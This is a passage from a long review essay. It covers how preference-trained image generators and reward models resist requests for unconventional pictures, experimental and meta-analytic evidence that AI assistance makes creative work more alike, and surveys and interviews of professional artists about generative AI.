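| The same, trained to follow instructions | 72.3% | 6.55 |
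| The same, trained on human preferences | 68.7% | 10.68 |
| Nano Banana | 99.0% | 2.74 |

DanceFlux gives the clearest evidence that reward training can override a request. For almost two in three prompts, the picture it made from the ugly prompt matched that prompt no better than the picture it made from the ordinary one. The effect looked smaller when measured with BLIP, a model that scores how well pictures match text, with a drop from 0.893 for Flux Dev to 0.813 for DanceFlux.

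The other comparisons are less consistent. PrefFlux had a slightly higher success rate than Flux Dev. Preference training lowered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's success rate by only two points, which could easily be chance, but it raised the ugly pictures' HPSv3 scores by about four. A picture counts as a success even if it is only slightly gloomier than the alternative, so it can succeed and still look polished.

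Flux Krea did best in its family even though its developers also trained it on preferences. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because the developers started from an earlier, less polished version of Flux and trained it only lightly, or because they aimed for a particular taste instead of a general average. Either explanation would mean developers can use preference training without making a generator unresponsive to artists.

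In another test, the researchers gave DanceFlux and Flux Krea ugly pictures that Nano Banana had made successfully, along with the prompts for ugly pictures. Both models made the pictures more conventional, with DanceFlux raising their HPSv3 scores by an average of 3.13 points and Flux Krea by 2.18. Because DanceFlux moved away from a good starting point, the lack of one evidently isn't its only problem.

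The results for emotions were similar. On a BLIP-based score, DanceFlux got 0.61 for happy faces, about the same as Nano Banana. For angry faces it got only 0.27, against 0.51 for Flux Dev and 0.84 for Nano Banana. This would soon be a problem for someone illustrating a picture book about grief.

### How reward models score unconventional work

Guo and colleagues also tested the reward models by giving each one a prompt for an ugly picture and both pictures. HPSv3 scored the requested picture higher in 38% of pairs, which is worse than chance. PickScore did so in 85%, and BLIP, which has no training in aesthetic preferences, in 97%. A language model chose the correct answer for each pair, so these figures measure agreement with that model.

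HPSv3 is the latest in a series of reward models. The original HPS picked the requested picture in 84% of pairs, and version 2.1 did so in 57%. Over roughly the same series, Ma and colleagues report that the models steadily improved at predicting which picture annotators would choose. A reward model can apparently get better at predicting majority taste while getting worse at picking the requested picture when the request goes against that taste.

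Famous art can also get low scores. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI pictures typically score 10 to 15. Nano Banana's ordinary pictures in the main test averaged 12.1 (standard deviation 2.98), so *The Scream* scored about 2.3 standard deviations below them. Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 artworks from a research collection, and these averaged 5.86. On Ma and colleagues' leaderboard, that average would fall between two open-weight generators, Hunyuan at 8.19 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium at 5.31.

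These scores are a weaker test than the paired pictures. Annotators compared pictures made for the same prompt, so the pairwise formula doesn't measure how often people would choose an AI picture of something else over *The Scream*. A painting's score also depends on its caption, which a language model wrote. Guo and colleagues checked the captions with BLIP and found that they fitted the artworks well, but that doesn't show that HPSv3 interpreted them correctly. The low scores would still matter if developers used HPSv3 to train a generator, because the training would make the generator less likely to produce pictures like these.

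### What a 94% preference means

One of Guo and colleagues' paired examples shows how a reward model can favour the wrong picture. HPSv3 judged both pictures against the ugly prompt. The conventional picture scored 14.56 and the requested one 11.89, a difference of 2.67. The formula gives

1/(1 + exp(−2.67)) ≈ 0.94

or a 94% probability that a person would choose the conventional picture. In another of their examples, with scores of 10.43 and 6.50, the probability is 98%.

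HPSv3 defines preference slightly differently. It describes each picture's score as a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. The probability that one picture is preferred to another is the pairwise formula averaged over both curves. The usage example in Ma and colleagues' released code gives only μ, and the published scores appear to be these means.

When the means differ, averaging over the uncertainty always brings the probability closer to 50%, so 94% is an upper limit. If both scores had a standard deviation of 1, the probability would be about 88%, and if both had a standard deviation of 3, about 72%. It would stay above 50% however large the standard deviations were, so the requested picture would never be the favourite.

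The 94% is a prediction about annotators, and it may be too high. On its own test set, HPSv3 matched people's choices in 76.9% of pairs. For its main training data, Ma and colleagues kept only pairs on which the annotators agreed strongly, with a confidence of at least 95%, so that data included few close calls.

Guo and colleagues object that this selection discards the disagreements that would reveal unusual tastes. They also point out that 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40. The objection to the selection is fair, but about two-fifths of the training pairs, taken from Midjourney users' choices and two earlier datasets, didn't go through the same selection. Developers also have a good reason to remove pairs with divided votes, because some of the disagreement comes from careless clicking and the votes alone don't show which disagreements reflect taste.

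The annotators were told not to judge pictures only by how well they matched the prompt, so they could correctly choose a prettier picture that fitted less well. Guo and colleagues accept that such results reflect what developers intended and don't call them a technical failure. But they become a problem when a developer uses them to train a tool for someone who meant the prompt literally.

### Do artists adapt to the model?

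Developers use "alignment" to mean training a model to behave as people want. Guo and colleagues argue that people can also adapt to the model, which they call "reversed alignment". If a generator keeps replacing a requested look with a prettier one, users may come to see their own idea as a mistake and start asking for what the model does well.

This seems plausible. An illustrator with a deadline will probably accept the bright kitchen after the tenth attempt, and may not ask for a dim one next time. If many users did the same, their work could become more alike. But Guo and colleagues argue for reversed alignment without testing it. Their main experiments measure models and pictures, and none follows a person using a generator.

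Artists may also resist, like the queer artists who set out to test or break DALL-E 3. Others might switch to another generator or go back to drawing. Researchers could test for reversed alignment by randomly giving artists either a strongly aligned generator or its original version for several months, then asking both groups to make new work without AI. It would be good evidence of reversed alignment if the first group's work had moved towards the generator's style.

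A workshop paper, *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, argues that a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have given Manet's *Olympia* a below-average score, and that new movements have historically begun with work that contemporary taste rejected. Bad reviews didn't affect Manet's ability to paint *Olympia*, whereas reward training can make such a picture harder to produce in the first place. The historical argument has a selection problem, since people remember the rejected paintings that later became famous and forget most of the others.

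### Attractive defaults and personal settings

The main reply to Guo and colleagues is that most people want attractive pictures. Someone who asks for a birthday card with a cat on it would want the cat to be well lit, and shouldn't have to ask for that every time. There is some evidence that reward models help produce pictures people like. Ma and colleagues used different reward models to choose and refine pictures, then had people compare 100 pairs. People preferred the pictures made using HPSv3 to those made using ImageReward 87% of the time.

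Guo and colleagues accept general taste as a reasonable default and object only when it overrides an explicit request. Nano Banana made attractive pictures from plain captions and followed almost all the prompts for ugly ones, which suggests that a company doesn't have to choose between a pleasing default and following requests.

A second objection is that the ugly prompts ask for technical faults that nobody wants. Guo and colleagues answer that only one of their 12 dimensions, clarity, could count as a technical fault, and that photographers use blur deliberately. Their answer is convincing for blur and gloom, which have long histories in art. But the prompts combined randomly chosen defects with captions of ordinary photographs, so they probably don't resemble what artists ask for. Testing real briefs from illustrators and photographers would show how often the problem comes up in their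 work.

Artists can also change the default on some services. Midjourney, for example, has offered a "raw" mode that applies less of its own style, a number that sets the strength of that style, and personal profiles based on a user's choices between pictures. Guo and colleagues want developers to let people switch aesthetic alignment off entirely. Developers could easily do this if they kept a version of the model from before that alignment. A switch would help less with a style that comes from filtering, because the model never learned much about the pictures that were filtered out.

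Personalization uses the individual user's preferences instead of the average annotator's. Mo and colleagues' system uses pictures that a person has liked and disliked to predict whether they will like a new one. It assumes that people fall into groups with similar tastes, so it can use what it learned from some users to make predictions about others. For example, one user it had not seen in training resembled an earlier user who liked dramatic skies, silhouettes and night scenes. Mo and colleagues report that their system predicts preferences more accurately than existing methods.

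Predicting an artist's preferences would help if the artist has a steady style that other people share. It would help less with a new direction, because the predictions rely on what the artist liked before, and an artist with very unusual taste may not fit any of the groups used to make them. Artists also make pictures that don't match their own taste. For example, a graphic novelist who loves dramatic skies may still need 12 pages of a drab office.

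A taste profile stored on a company's servers also makes it harder for an artist to switch to another service. An artist who trained a profile by making 2,000 choices between pictures would have to start again elsewhere, unless the company let them export the choices. Repeating them at six seconds each would take more than three hours.

### Open-weight models had the problem too

Nine of the ten generators that Guo and colleagues tested are open-weight models or modified versions of them. The only closed one, Google's Nano Banana, followed the ugly prompts best, so the study does not support the idea that closed ownership causes a narrow style. An artist who downloads DanceFlux will have more trouble generating an image of a dim kitchen than a Nano Banana customer will, at least until they fine-tune the model or choose another.

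Guo and colleagues say that OpenAI's GPT-Image also handles both conventional and ugly pictures well, but one closed model can't represent the rest. Midjourney, Adobe's Firefly and others could do much better or worse. A good result in 2026 may also not hold in 2027.

Closed ownership makes the cause of a style harder to find. Researchers could show what reward training did to Flux Dev because they could run it with and without that training. Outsiders can prompt Nano Banana and look at the pictures, but they can't compare the model with an earlier stage of its training. If a future version started brightening every kitchen, users couldn't tell whether Google had changed the training pictures, the reward model or the hidden instructions.

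## Does using the same few systems make creative work more alike?

If a company changed its image generator to brighten every kitchen, pictures by thousands of illustrators would become more alike. Researchers call a loss of variety across many people's work homogenization. It can happen even when each work improves, so nobody can detect it from a single picture or story. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which some people write with AI and others write alone.

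### Measuring variety

One way to measure the variety of a set of works is to take every possible pair, measure how different the two works are, and average the results. A set of *n* works has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so

variety = (sum of the distances between all pairs) ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

For text, researchers usually calculate the distances with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists, so it is 0 if they point the same way and close to 1 if the texts have little in common.

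Suppose three people each write a short story, one about a beekeeper in court, one about two sisters repainting a boat, and one about a night bus that misses its last stop. Each writer asks the same chatbot to improve the plot, and all three accept its suggestion that the main character should find a letter from a dead relative. The invented figures below show what could happen.

| | Written alone | After the chatbot's suggestion |
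|---|---|---|
| Readers' rating, beekeeper story | 5 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| Readers' rating, boat story | 6 | 7 |
| Readers' rating, bus story | 4 | 6 |
| Distance, beekeeper to boat | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Distance, beekeeper to bus | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Distance, boat to bus | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Variety (average distance) | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Every story gets a better rating, but the set loses a quarter of its variety. Each writer sees only one story and has no reason to notice, but a magazine editor who received all three would notice the letters.

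Different embedding models give very different distances, so these figures can be compared only within a study. Some researchers also compare each work with the average of its group rather than with every other work, which produces higher similarity scores.

### Better stories, less variety

The question became prominent with *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). In its experiment, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI.

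Stories by writers who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning how well a story suited its readers and might work as a published book. Before writing, everyone took a short creativity test in which they named ten unrelated words. People who scored low on the test gained most from the AI ideas, while those who scored high gained little.

The AI-assisted stories were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of its group rose from about 90 by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 points with five, an increase of roughly 1%. Accounts of this experiment often give much larger figures, 10.7% and 8.9%. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025), for example, describes them as rises in similarity. But Doshi and Hauser got these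 percentages by dividing the increases by 8.1 points, the gap between the most and least typical of the stories written without AI.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off. A writer who wants a good rating should accept the AI's idea, even though readers then get a narrower range of stories. But their writers weren't professionals, the stories were very short, and nobody could revise a draft with the AI or tell it what kind of idea they wanted.

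### How large is the effect?

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports the increase as *d* = 0.334, meaning that the averages of the two groups differ by about a third of the typical spread within a group.

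If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, this difference means that a randomly chosen AI-assisted work will be more typical of its group than a randomly chosen unaided work is of its own about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. Many people who use AI will therefore still produce something more unusual than many people who don't.

An earlier meta-analysis of 28 studies, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), estimated a much larger loss in the diversity of ideas, at *g* = −0.86, on nearly the same scale as *d*. Differences in the tasks may explain some of the gap. De Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest effect when people had to come up with ideas for a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and a weaker one in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip.

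Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that all 19 studies in the meta-analysis compared people using generative AI with people working without it. Some looked at essays and artworks published before and after AI tools became common, and the effect in these real-world studies was small but significant. Most of the research concerned text, and there was too little on music to draw conclusions, so we can't tell from the meta-analysis whether Suno's users are making more similar songs.

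De Rooij and Biskjaer describe the change as a "reorganization of creative diversity" rather than a loss of creativity. They are right that a person's work can get better while the group's work gets more uniform. But "reorganization" suggests that the missing variety reappears elsewhere, and an overall increase in similarity is not evidence of that.

### Paying people to be original

In many of these experiments, participants had little reason to make their work stand out. Someone earning a fixed fee for a short task may take the first acceptable suggestion and finish early. In *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested whether people would use AI differently if they had a reason to be original.

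The study randomly divided 200 people into four groups of 50. Everyone planned a story for up to five minutes without AI, then had about 20 minutes to write 250 to 350 words. Two groups could chat freely with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini while writing, and the other two worked alone. One group with AI and one without could earn a bonus of $2 to $7 if their stories ranked in the top quarter for originality. The other two groups could earn a bonus for organization and technique.

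Of the people who had AI, 91% asked it for a complete draft at least once. The drafts were very similar, and many began with some version of "I woke up in...". In the group paid for originality, the AI's first drafts had a variety score of 0.61 (1 minus their average similarity of 0.39). By the end of the session, that group's stories scored 0.74, compared with 0.78 for stories by people who were also paid for originality but had no AI. Editing and further prompting therefore closed about three-quarters of the gap between the AI's first drafts and the stories written without AI.

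Paying people for originality rather than technique made stories written with AI more varied, but made no significant difference to stories written without it. The AI users paid for originality prompted the AI more but copied less of its text. Among all AI users, those who kept little of the AI's wording wrote stories about as varied as those written without AI. This last comparison is weaker evidence because people chose how much to keep, and confident writers may have kept less.

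People who kept most of the AI's text rated themselves more familiar with AI (2.5 out of 4) than those who kept little (1.8). Jo and Raghavan suggest that experienced users may trust the tool more, though they may also have had a goal other than originality, such as polish.

Working artists face both kinds of incentive. An illustrator hired for a recognizable personal style is in a similar position to the people paid for originality. A composer who supplies background music by the hour is closer to the other group, because the buyer may want something that sounds familiar.

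### Essays in a competition

College admissions also reward people for standing out, and Jo and Raghavan expected this competition to counteract some of AI's effect. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared 372,793 applicants' personal statements from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The variety of words increased, but the variety of ideas fell, both within each essay and between essays. Competition didn't prevent this decline, although it might have been larger without competition.

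Raters found the later essays more creative. Moon and colleagues attribute this to their richer vocabulary, which impressed readers even when they considered many essays together. An admissions officer, or an editor choosing among submissions, might therefore not notice that the ideas are becoming more alike.

Comparing essays from different years cannot show which applicants used AI, and other things changed over the same period. In 2023, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions, which may have affected what some applicants wrote about. The shift was strongest among applicants from minority groups, and either AI or the ruling could have contributed to that. But Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments, some with applicants from the same pool, in which using AI also made words more varied and ideas less varied. AI therefore probably caused at least part of the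 change.

### Ideas or polish

Jo and Raghavan's participants had a plan before they used the AI, which may be one reason their final stories stayed fairly varied. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), earlier experiments had seldom varied the stage at which a person contributes. Dong and Yakura (2026) varied it in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, with 644 people. About half were native English speakers, and the others had 34 different first languages.

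Each participant wrote four metaphors, for subjects such as the messiest room they had ever lived in, using the form "It feels like... This is because...". One group worked without AI. Another saw five complete suggestions from GPT-4o before writing each metaphor. People in the third group came up with their own metaphor first and then got suggestions only for the explanation.

The table shows how similar the average metaphor was to the rest of its group, so a higher number means less variety.

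| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggested the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggested only the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Metaphors suggested by AI made the work of both groups more uniform. When people thought of their own metaphors, AI help with the explanations did not significantly change how varied the metaphors were, but the explanations became more alike. When Dong and Yakura measured each metaphor together with its explanation, the work of people who used AI only for explanations was significantly more uniform than that of people without AI. Artists can therefore keep their ideas varied by thinking of them before using AI, but their finished work may still become more alike if AI does the finishing.

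Without AI, non-native speakers wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers. This advantage was no longer detectable when the AI supplied the ideas, and Dong and Yakura conclude that AI suggestions eliminated it. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than for the overall loss of variety, because the test of whether AI affected the two groups differently was not significant (*p* = 0.28). Non-native speakers who chose to use the AI in their own language tended to produce the most varied metaphors, but they may also have differed in other ways.

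A separate panel of 351 people rated the metaphors. AI suggestions made both groups' metaphors fit better, but only native speakers' metaphors became more novel and surprising. Most of the gain in novelty came from the weakest metaphors. The best ones improved less among native speakers and not measurably among non-native speakers. This matches Doshi and Hauser's finding that the most creative writers gained little, so the individual benefit of accepting AI ideas may be smallest for people who already write well.

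### Ten different assistants

The writers in Doshi and Hauser's study got ideas that GPT-4 had generated from the same prompt, with only the story topic changed. Wan and Kalman suspected that reusing this prompt, rather than AI itself, made the stories alike. When they ran the prompt for one topic 30 times, the plots had an average similarity of 91 out of 100.

They then used AI to create ten author personas with different cultures, interests and ways of thinking, and had GPT-4o write 30 plots as each persona. Plots by different personas had an average similarity of 83. The most distinctive persona was Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, whose plots included one about learning to communicate with aliens through inflatable balloon animals. The least distinctive was Elena, a North American interested in business and graphic novels.

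Next, 97 people wrote stories after being offered no AI plots, one plot or up to five, drawn at random from the 300. The AI-assisted stories were no more alike than the unaided ones. On one measure, stories by people offered a single plot were significantly more varied, but the difference was not significant on a stricter test (*p* = 0.064).

The experiment was small, with only a 55% chance of detecting differences of the size that Wan and Kalman observed, but it is more informative about large effects. Their published results imply a plausible range of about −1.4 to +0.4 points for the change in similarity with one plot. Doshi and Hauser's increase of 0.87 lies outside that range, so the personas probably made a difference. The experiment would have been more convincing with a group that received ordinary GPT-4o plots. Without one, Wan and Kalman had to compare their results with an older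 experiment that used different people and an older model.

Dong and Yakura also tried personas, with less success. They built one for each of their 644 writers from details such as age, education and first language, and had three models write metaphors using these personas. Every set of AI metaphors was less varied than every set written by people, including people who used AI suggestions. Metaphors from the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had 75% of the variety of those by unaided writers. Raising the models' randomness had limited benefit. At the highest setting, GPT-4o mini's metaphors were more varied, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

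These two results are compatible. Wan and Kalman gave AI plots to people, who added their own variety when they wrote the stories, while Dong and Yakura replaced the people. Wan and Kalman also made their personas deliberately colourful, and a model has little to work with when it is told only that someone is 36 and has a degree.

Another approach is to steer the system away from common answers. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) describes a technique that raised the variety of AI text by 85% to 167% in computer tests. Of 16 regular users who tried it, 11 said they would use its strongest version for several tasks, compared with three for the ordinary versions. The sample is too small to show that the technique would make users' finished work more varied.

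Any writer can ask a chatbot to imitate a persona, whether the model is closed or open-weight. But people who type a plain request get whatever the system's hidden instructions and training produce. On a closed service, only the company could give different users different personas by default.

### Would changing supplier help?

Suppose everyone uses AI, and only works made with the same system are unusually alike. If there is one system, every pair of works is unusually alike. If people divide equally among four systems, only a quarter of the pairs are, so the loss of variety falls by three-quarters. More competing companies would then solve most of the problem, but only if their systems differ from one another.

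Wenger and Kenett's preprint *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) tests whether language models' answers are more alike than people's. It compares 22 models with 102 people on three standard creativity tests. The main comparison uses seven models, each from a different developer. *PNAS Nexus* published the paper in 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. The table shows the average distance between answers.

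| Test | Seven language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| List creative uses for a common object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Write a chain of words, each prompted by the last | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Name ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models did about as well as people on originality. But their answers overlapped much more, so seven people would give a far wider range of ideas than seven models. Telling the models to be as bold as possible and promising $200 for the best score raised the distance between their answers on the first test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human level.

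Part of the gap comes from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the models' average distance was 0.708 and people's was 0.850, a gap about half the size of the original. The tests also produce lists, and two models that both suggest using a book as a doorstop could still write quite different novels.

The same study also compared five versions of Meta's Llama with one another. Their average distance on the first test was 0.441, almost the same as the 0.445 for models from different companies. On average, a writer who switched from Llama to another company's model would therefore get answers hardly more different than a writer who switched to another version of Llama. The choice of supplier could still matter, because thousands of people using exactly the same version might get answers that are more alike than those from different versions.

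The models may also be converging. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. For lists of unusual uses, the average distance between models from different providers fell from about 0.50 among the earliest releases to below 0.40 among the latest. For 100 requests that people had made to real chatbots, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues recommend checking whether newer models write longer or more similarly organized answers, which would make their scores converge even if their ideas did not.

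Scores like these can exaggerate how alike the ideas are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known claim that language models give nearly interchangeable answers to open questions. The original research counted two answers as converging if their similarity was above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs passed this threshold even when the two answers expressed different ideas, simply because they responded to the same prompt. Some extra similarity remained after they allowed for this. The problem affects Wenger and Kenett's main result less, because the people and models they compared answered the same questions.

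Dong and Yakura argue that spreading users across providers would not restore variety, because the different models are "all the same neighbor". Their experiment doesn't test this, since they measured each model's metaphors separately. An easy next step would be to combine the three sets and measure their variety.

### Shared models and closed ownership

None of these findings shows that closed ownership makes creative work more alike. Doshi and Hauser, Wan and Kalman, Jo and Raghavan, and Dong and Yakura each gave participants an OpenAI model and compared them with people who had no AI. Any difference between the groups could come from using AI at all or from everyone sharing one model. None of the experiments included a third group using an open-weight model of similar quality, so they can't show whether the company's control of the weights had any effect.

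The studies of models include both open-weight and closed models but weren't designed to compare the two groups. Wenger and Kenett tested open-weight models such as Llama and Phi alongside closed ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini. Patel and colleagues studied 33 closed and 34 open-weight models, enough to check whether the closed ones resemble one another more than the open ones do, but their main analysis is about change over time. In Dong and Yakura's persona test, the open-weight model Qwen came slightly behind Claude and well ahead of GPT-4o mini, but a comparison of three models can't separate the effect of ownership from the effects of size, age and training.

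Open-weight models can converge on similar images. Arend Hintze and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The weights of both are free to download. The generator made a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it, and the description became the next prompt. After 100 rounds, 700 such chains had settled into 12 kinds of image, including stormy lighthouses, city streets at night and grand interiors.

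Nobody chose or corrected a picture during those rounds, so work probably becomes less alike when artists use the same models than it did in the loop. In Jo and Raghavan's experiment, people's choices moved the stories away from the AI's drafts. The loop is closer to an automated service that makes and captions pictures without anyone looking at them.

Ownership could still affect variety indirectly. Suno moved all its users to v6 at once. If the model had been open-weight, some users would have stayed on old versions or on versions fine-tuned on their own work. Their songs might not have been more varied as a result, since the different versions of Llama gave similar answers. Models that artists have fine-tuned separately may differ more, and researchers could test this by giving one group a shared model and another group personal versions of it.

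### After people stop using AI

AI may make people's work more alike even after they stop using it, so an artist might not recover by working without it for a while. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports a seven-day experiment with 61 college students and a follow-up 30 days later. One group used ChatGPT for creative tasks and the other worked without it. The ChatGPT users did better for five days, but they lost their advantage on day 7 and at the follow-up, when they had to work without it. Their ideas remained more alike than the other group's.

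De Rooij and Biskjaer found a similar pattern in a few studies that gave people a new creative task after they had used AI. They call the evidence preliminary and compare the effect to fixation, in which seeing an example makes it harder to think of something different. If fixation is the explanation, the students may simply have remembered AI suggestions that other students had also seen, and how they think in general may not have changed.

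A remembered suggestion probably matters less to a professional artist, who sees other artists' work, takes on new briefs and has habits that predate AI. But an artist who has used one generator every day for three years has seen far more of its suggestions than a student does in five days. A follow-up study after a year, with unfamiliar tasks and people who had used different systems, would help show whether the sameness fades and whether it depends on the system.

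## What do working artists report?

Few of the people in those experiments were professional artists, who already have skills, clients and a reputation when they decide whether to use AI. Several research teams have asked professionals how that decision has affected them. The answers differ widely, partly because each team found its artists in a different way.

### Artists who trained their own models

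*Artists on a Decade of AI Evolution* (Sanchez, Dzhimova et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 30 people who had made at least one work with or about machine learning before 2020, years before ChatGPT or Midjourney came out. The researchers listed 124 candidates from online galleries, wrote to 70 and interviewed those who agreed, nearly all between September and December 2024. Two of the 30 work as a duo, so there were 29 interviews.

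In the late 2010s, an artist could control almost every stage of making art with a generative model, starting with the training images. For *Myriad (Tulips)* (2018), Anna Ridler collected a large set of tulip photographs by hand and exhibited it with a video from a model trained on it. For *Infinite Skulls* (2019), Robbie Barrat and the painter Ronan Barrot used a model to generate paintings that Barrot could plausibly have made. These models were small enough for one person to train, and some artists trained theirs badly on purpose, for example by stopping before the model had properly learned its training images, which left the pictures vague and unstable.

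Artists could also work inside the model, which they can't do with a closed one. A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which transforms them. By changing the numbers in a middle layer, an artist could make a face stretch, repeat or fall apart in ways that nobody would think to describe in a prompt.

### What has become harder

In 11 of the 29 interviews, artists described a shift from the glitchy, abstract pictures of early models to realistic and often predictable ones. Six rejected realism for its own sake, while three welcomed what it made possible. Seven found prompting restrictive. One said the interesting part of a model is the link between a label and an image, which is "absolutely fixed" in current systems. Artists who label their own training pictures can tag a tulip as "grief" and see what images the model produces, but a commercial generator already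 links the word to typical images of grief.

Some of this may be nostalgia. One artist compared the older pictures to vinyl records, and another recalled that their look had itself become a cliché once the models were popular.

Seven artists also said they can do less with a model now that companies run it as a service. One said of having a copy on their own machine, "I can misuse this model, I can hack this model". Closed ownership clearly causes that loss, but artists also blamed the models' size and complexity. One said large models cost so much to make that they are "almost necessarily fixed products, not processes", and another found the design of newer networks too hard to understand. Even an artist who could download such a model could still have no way to train one from scratch on their own images.

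One artist regretted that they now learn much less from the money they spend on generative AI. In the early years "dollars went into learning", because they spent the money on setting up a graphics card and found out how everything worked along the way. Now they pay a company for each request.

The researchers asked open questions, so these counts show only how many interviews a subject came up in. The other 22 may have been happy with closed services or may have talked about something else. The sample also consists of people who chose to work with machine learning when it was difficult, and illustrators who never wanted to take a model apart won't miss being able to do so.

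### Where the early users disagree

The artists disagreed about ethics. Four thought large models were unavoidably unethical, because nobody could collect that much data with proper care for the people who made it. One of them doubted that fine-tuning helps, since a fine-tuned model is still built on the original. Another artist held back a finished work for about six months because of ethical doubts. Three others said artists are responsible only for how they use a model, and three more put creative freedom first. One of these last three said they would train on all the music in the world if they could download it. Objections to the training data apply equally to open-weight models.

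They also disagreed about how popular AI products had affected their work. Three found that the public now understood it more easily. Six said the opposite, including a poet who writes with computer programs and has to explain that this doesn't mean asking ChatGPT for a poem about snow. Five had met hostility from other artists or institutions. One, who is also an illustrator, said some people now refuse to work with them because of AI, though nobody had minded three or four years earlier. These artists have lost some control over how people see their work, whether or not they use the companies' products.

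Some of the artists want to turn away from the race for new AI. Six intend to put ideas before technology and work more slowly, three will keep misusing AI to criticise it, and two are thinking of leaving machine learning altogether. One of those two said that working by avoiding everything the technology does "doesn't feel good".

Another six keep adding new tools. A member of one collective looks out for new methods because the group has ideas it couldn't carry out with earlier models. Others mix AI with older techniques to avoid the usual AI look. One well-known artist is becoming a supplier by founding a museum of data and AI art that will also sell access to models trained on nature data.

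Six more artists are staying with a small set of tools they know well. One still works with photography and DeepDream, an early technique that exaggerates the patterns a network detects in a picture. Another has spent years with self-organizing maps, a method for arranging similar items near one another, on a graphics card with only three gigabytes of memory. No company can retire these tools, so this is the most independent of the three directions, but it rules out most of what newer models can do. All three directions are intentions, and the researchers didn't check what the artists did next.

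### Five years with 17 Chinese painters

For *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned the same 17 digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025, so they relied less on memory than interviews about the past do. They recruited the painters, 11 professionals and six hobbyists, through Chinese social media. Each year the painters rated a set of statements from 0 to 10 and then gave an interview.

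| Year | Average attitude to using AI in creative work | What painters described |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.2 | Trying free apps for fun |
| 2022 | 1.2 | Anger at "soulless" pictures and fear that companies would train on their work |
| 2023 | 5.1 | Saving AI pictures as references for colour |
| 2024 | 8.1 | Using AI for backgrounds and for rough sketches to show clients |
| 2025 | 7.6 | Boredom with polished pictures, worries about pay, and efforts to keep some of the work their own |

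Many painters started using AI because other people had. One professional said in 2024 that they had no choice, since their colleagues already used it and it could do ten days' drawing in a minute. Another said that when a painter didn't use AI for concept sketches, clients asked why. Hobbyists, who had no clients to satisfy, were slower to adopt it.

By 2025, some painters felt replaceable. Five reported lower pay, fewer jobs or unemployment. One used to make one game concept drawing a week, which was among the fastest rates in their company. With AI they could make three a day, or 15 times as many in a five-day week, but their salary had barely changed. The feeling was not only about wages, since a hobbyist also said, "I have no meaning anymore".

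The ratings don't fully match these interviews. In 2025, professionals gave the statement that AI may reduce demand or affect careers an average of only about 2.5 out of 10. An average can hide a few people who are doing badly, and those in work may have felt safe. The published record also contains errors. Meng and colleagues list one painter as leaving after 2022 but quote that painter on pay in 2025, and their averages for 2023 to 2025 are possible only if one more person answered each year than they report.

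The change in attitude is too large to be an arithmetic error, but its cause is uncertain. The models improved greatly over the same years, and the study doesn't separate the effect of that improvement from the effect of pressure from colleagues and clients. Its questions were also about AI in general, so the answers don't show whether the painters depended on a particular company.

Several painters keep control of part of the work. One sketches by hand, has AI add the colour, then corrects and finishes the picture manually. Another uses AI halfway through but always paints the character's face themselves.

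### Refusing AI at work

Most artists in a more recent survey don't use AI at all. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026, including illustrators, graphic designers, animators and tattoo artists. Three-quarters earned their living mainly from art. The researchers recruited 35 at a convention or through artists they trusted. They recruited the other 343 through social media and required evidence of professional work, such as a portfolio.

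In this group, 88% never used image generators in their work and 99% disliked generative AI. But they could not avoid it, since 45% came across AI images in their practice every day. Some clients sent AI pictures and expected the artist to develop them. One designer hadn't updated Photoshop "in ages" and kept having to turn off new features in other software.

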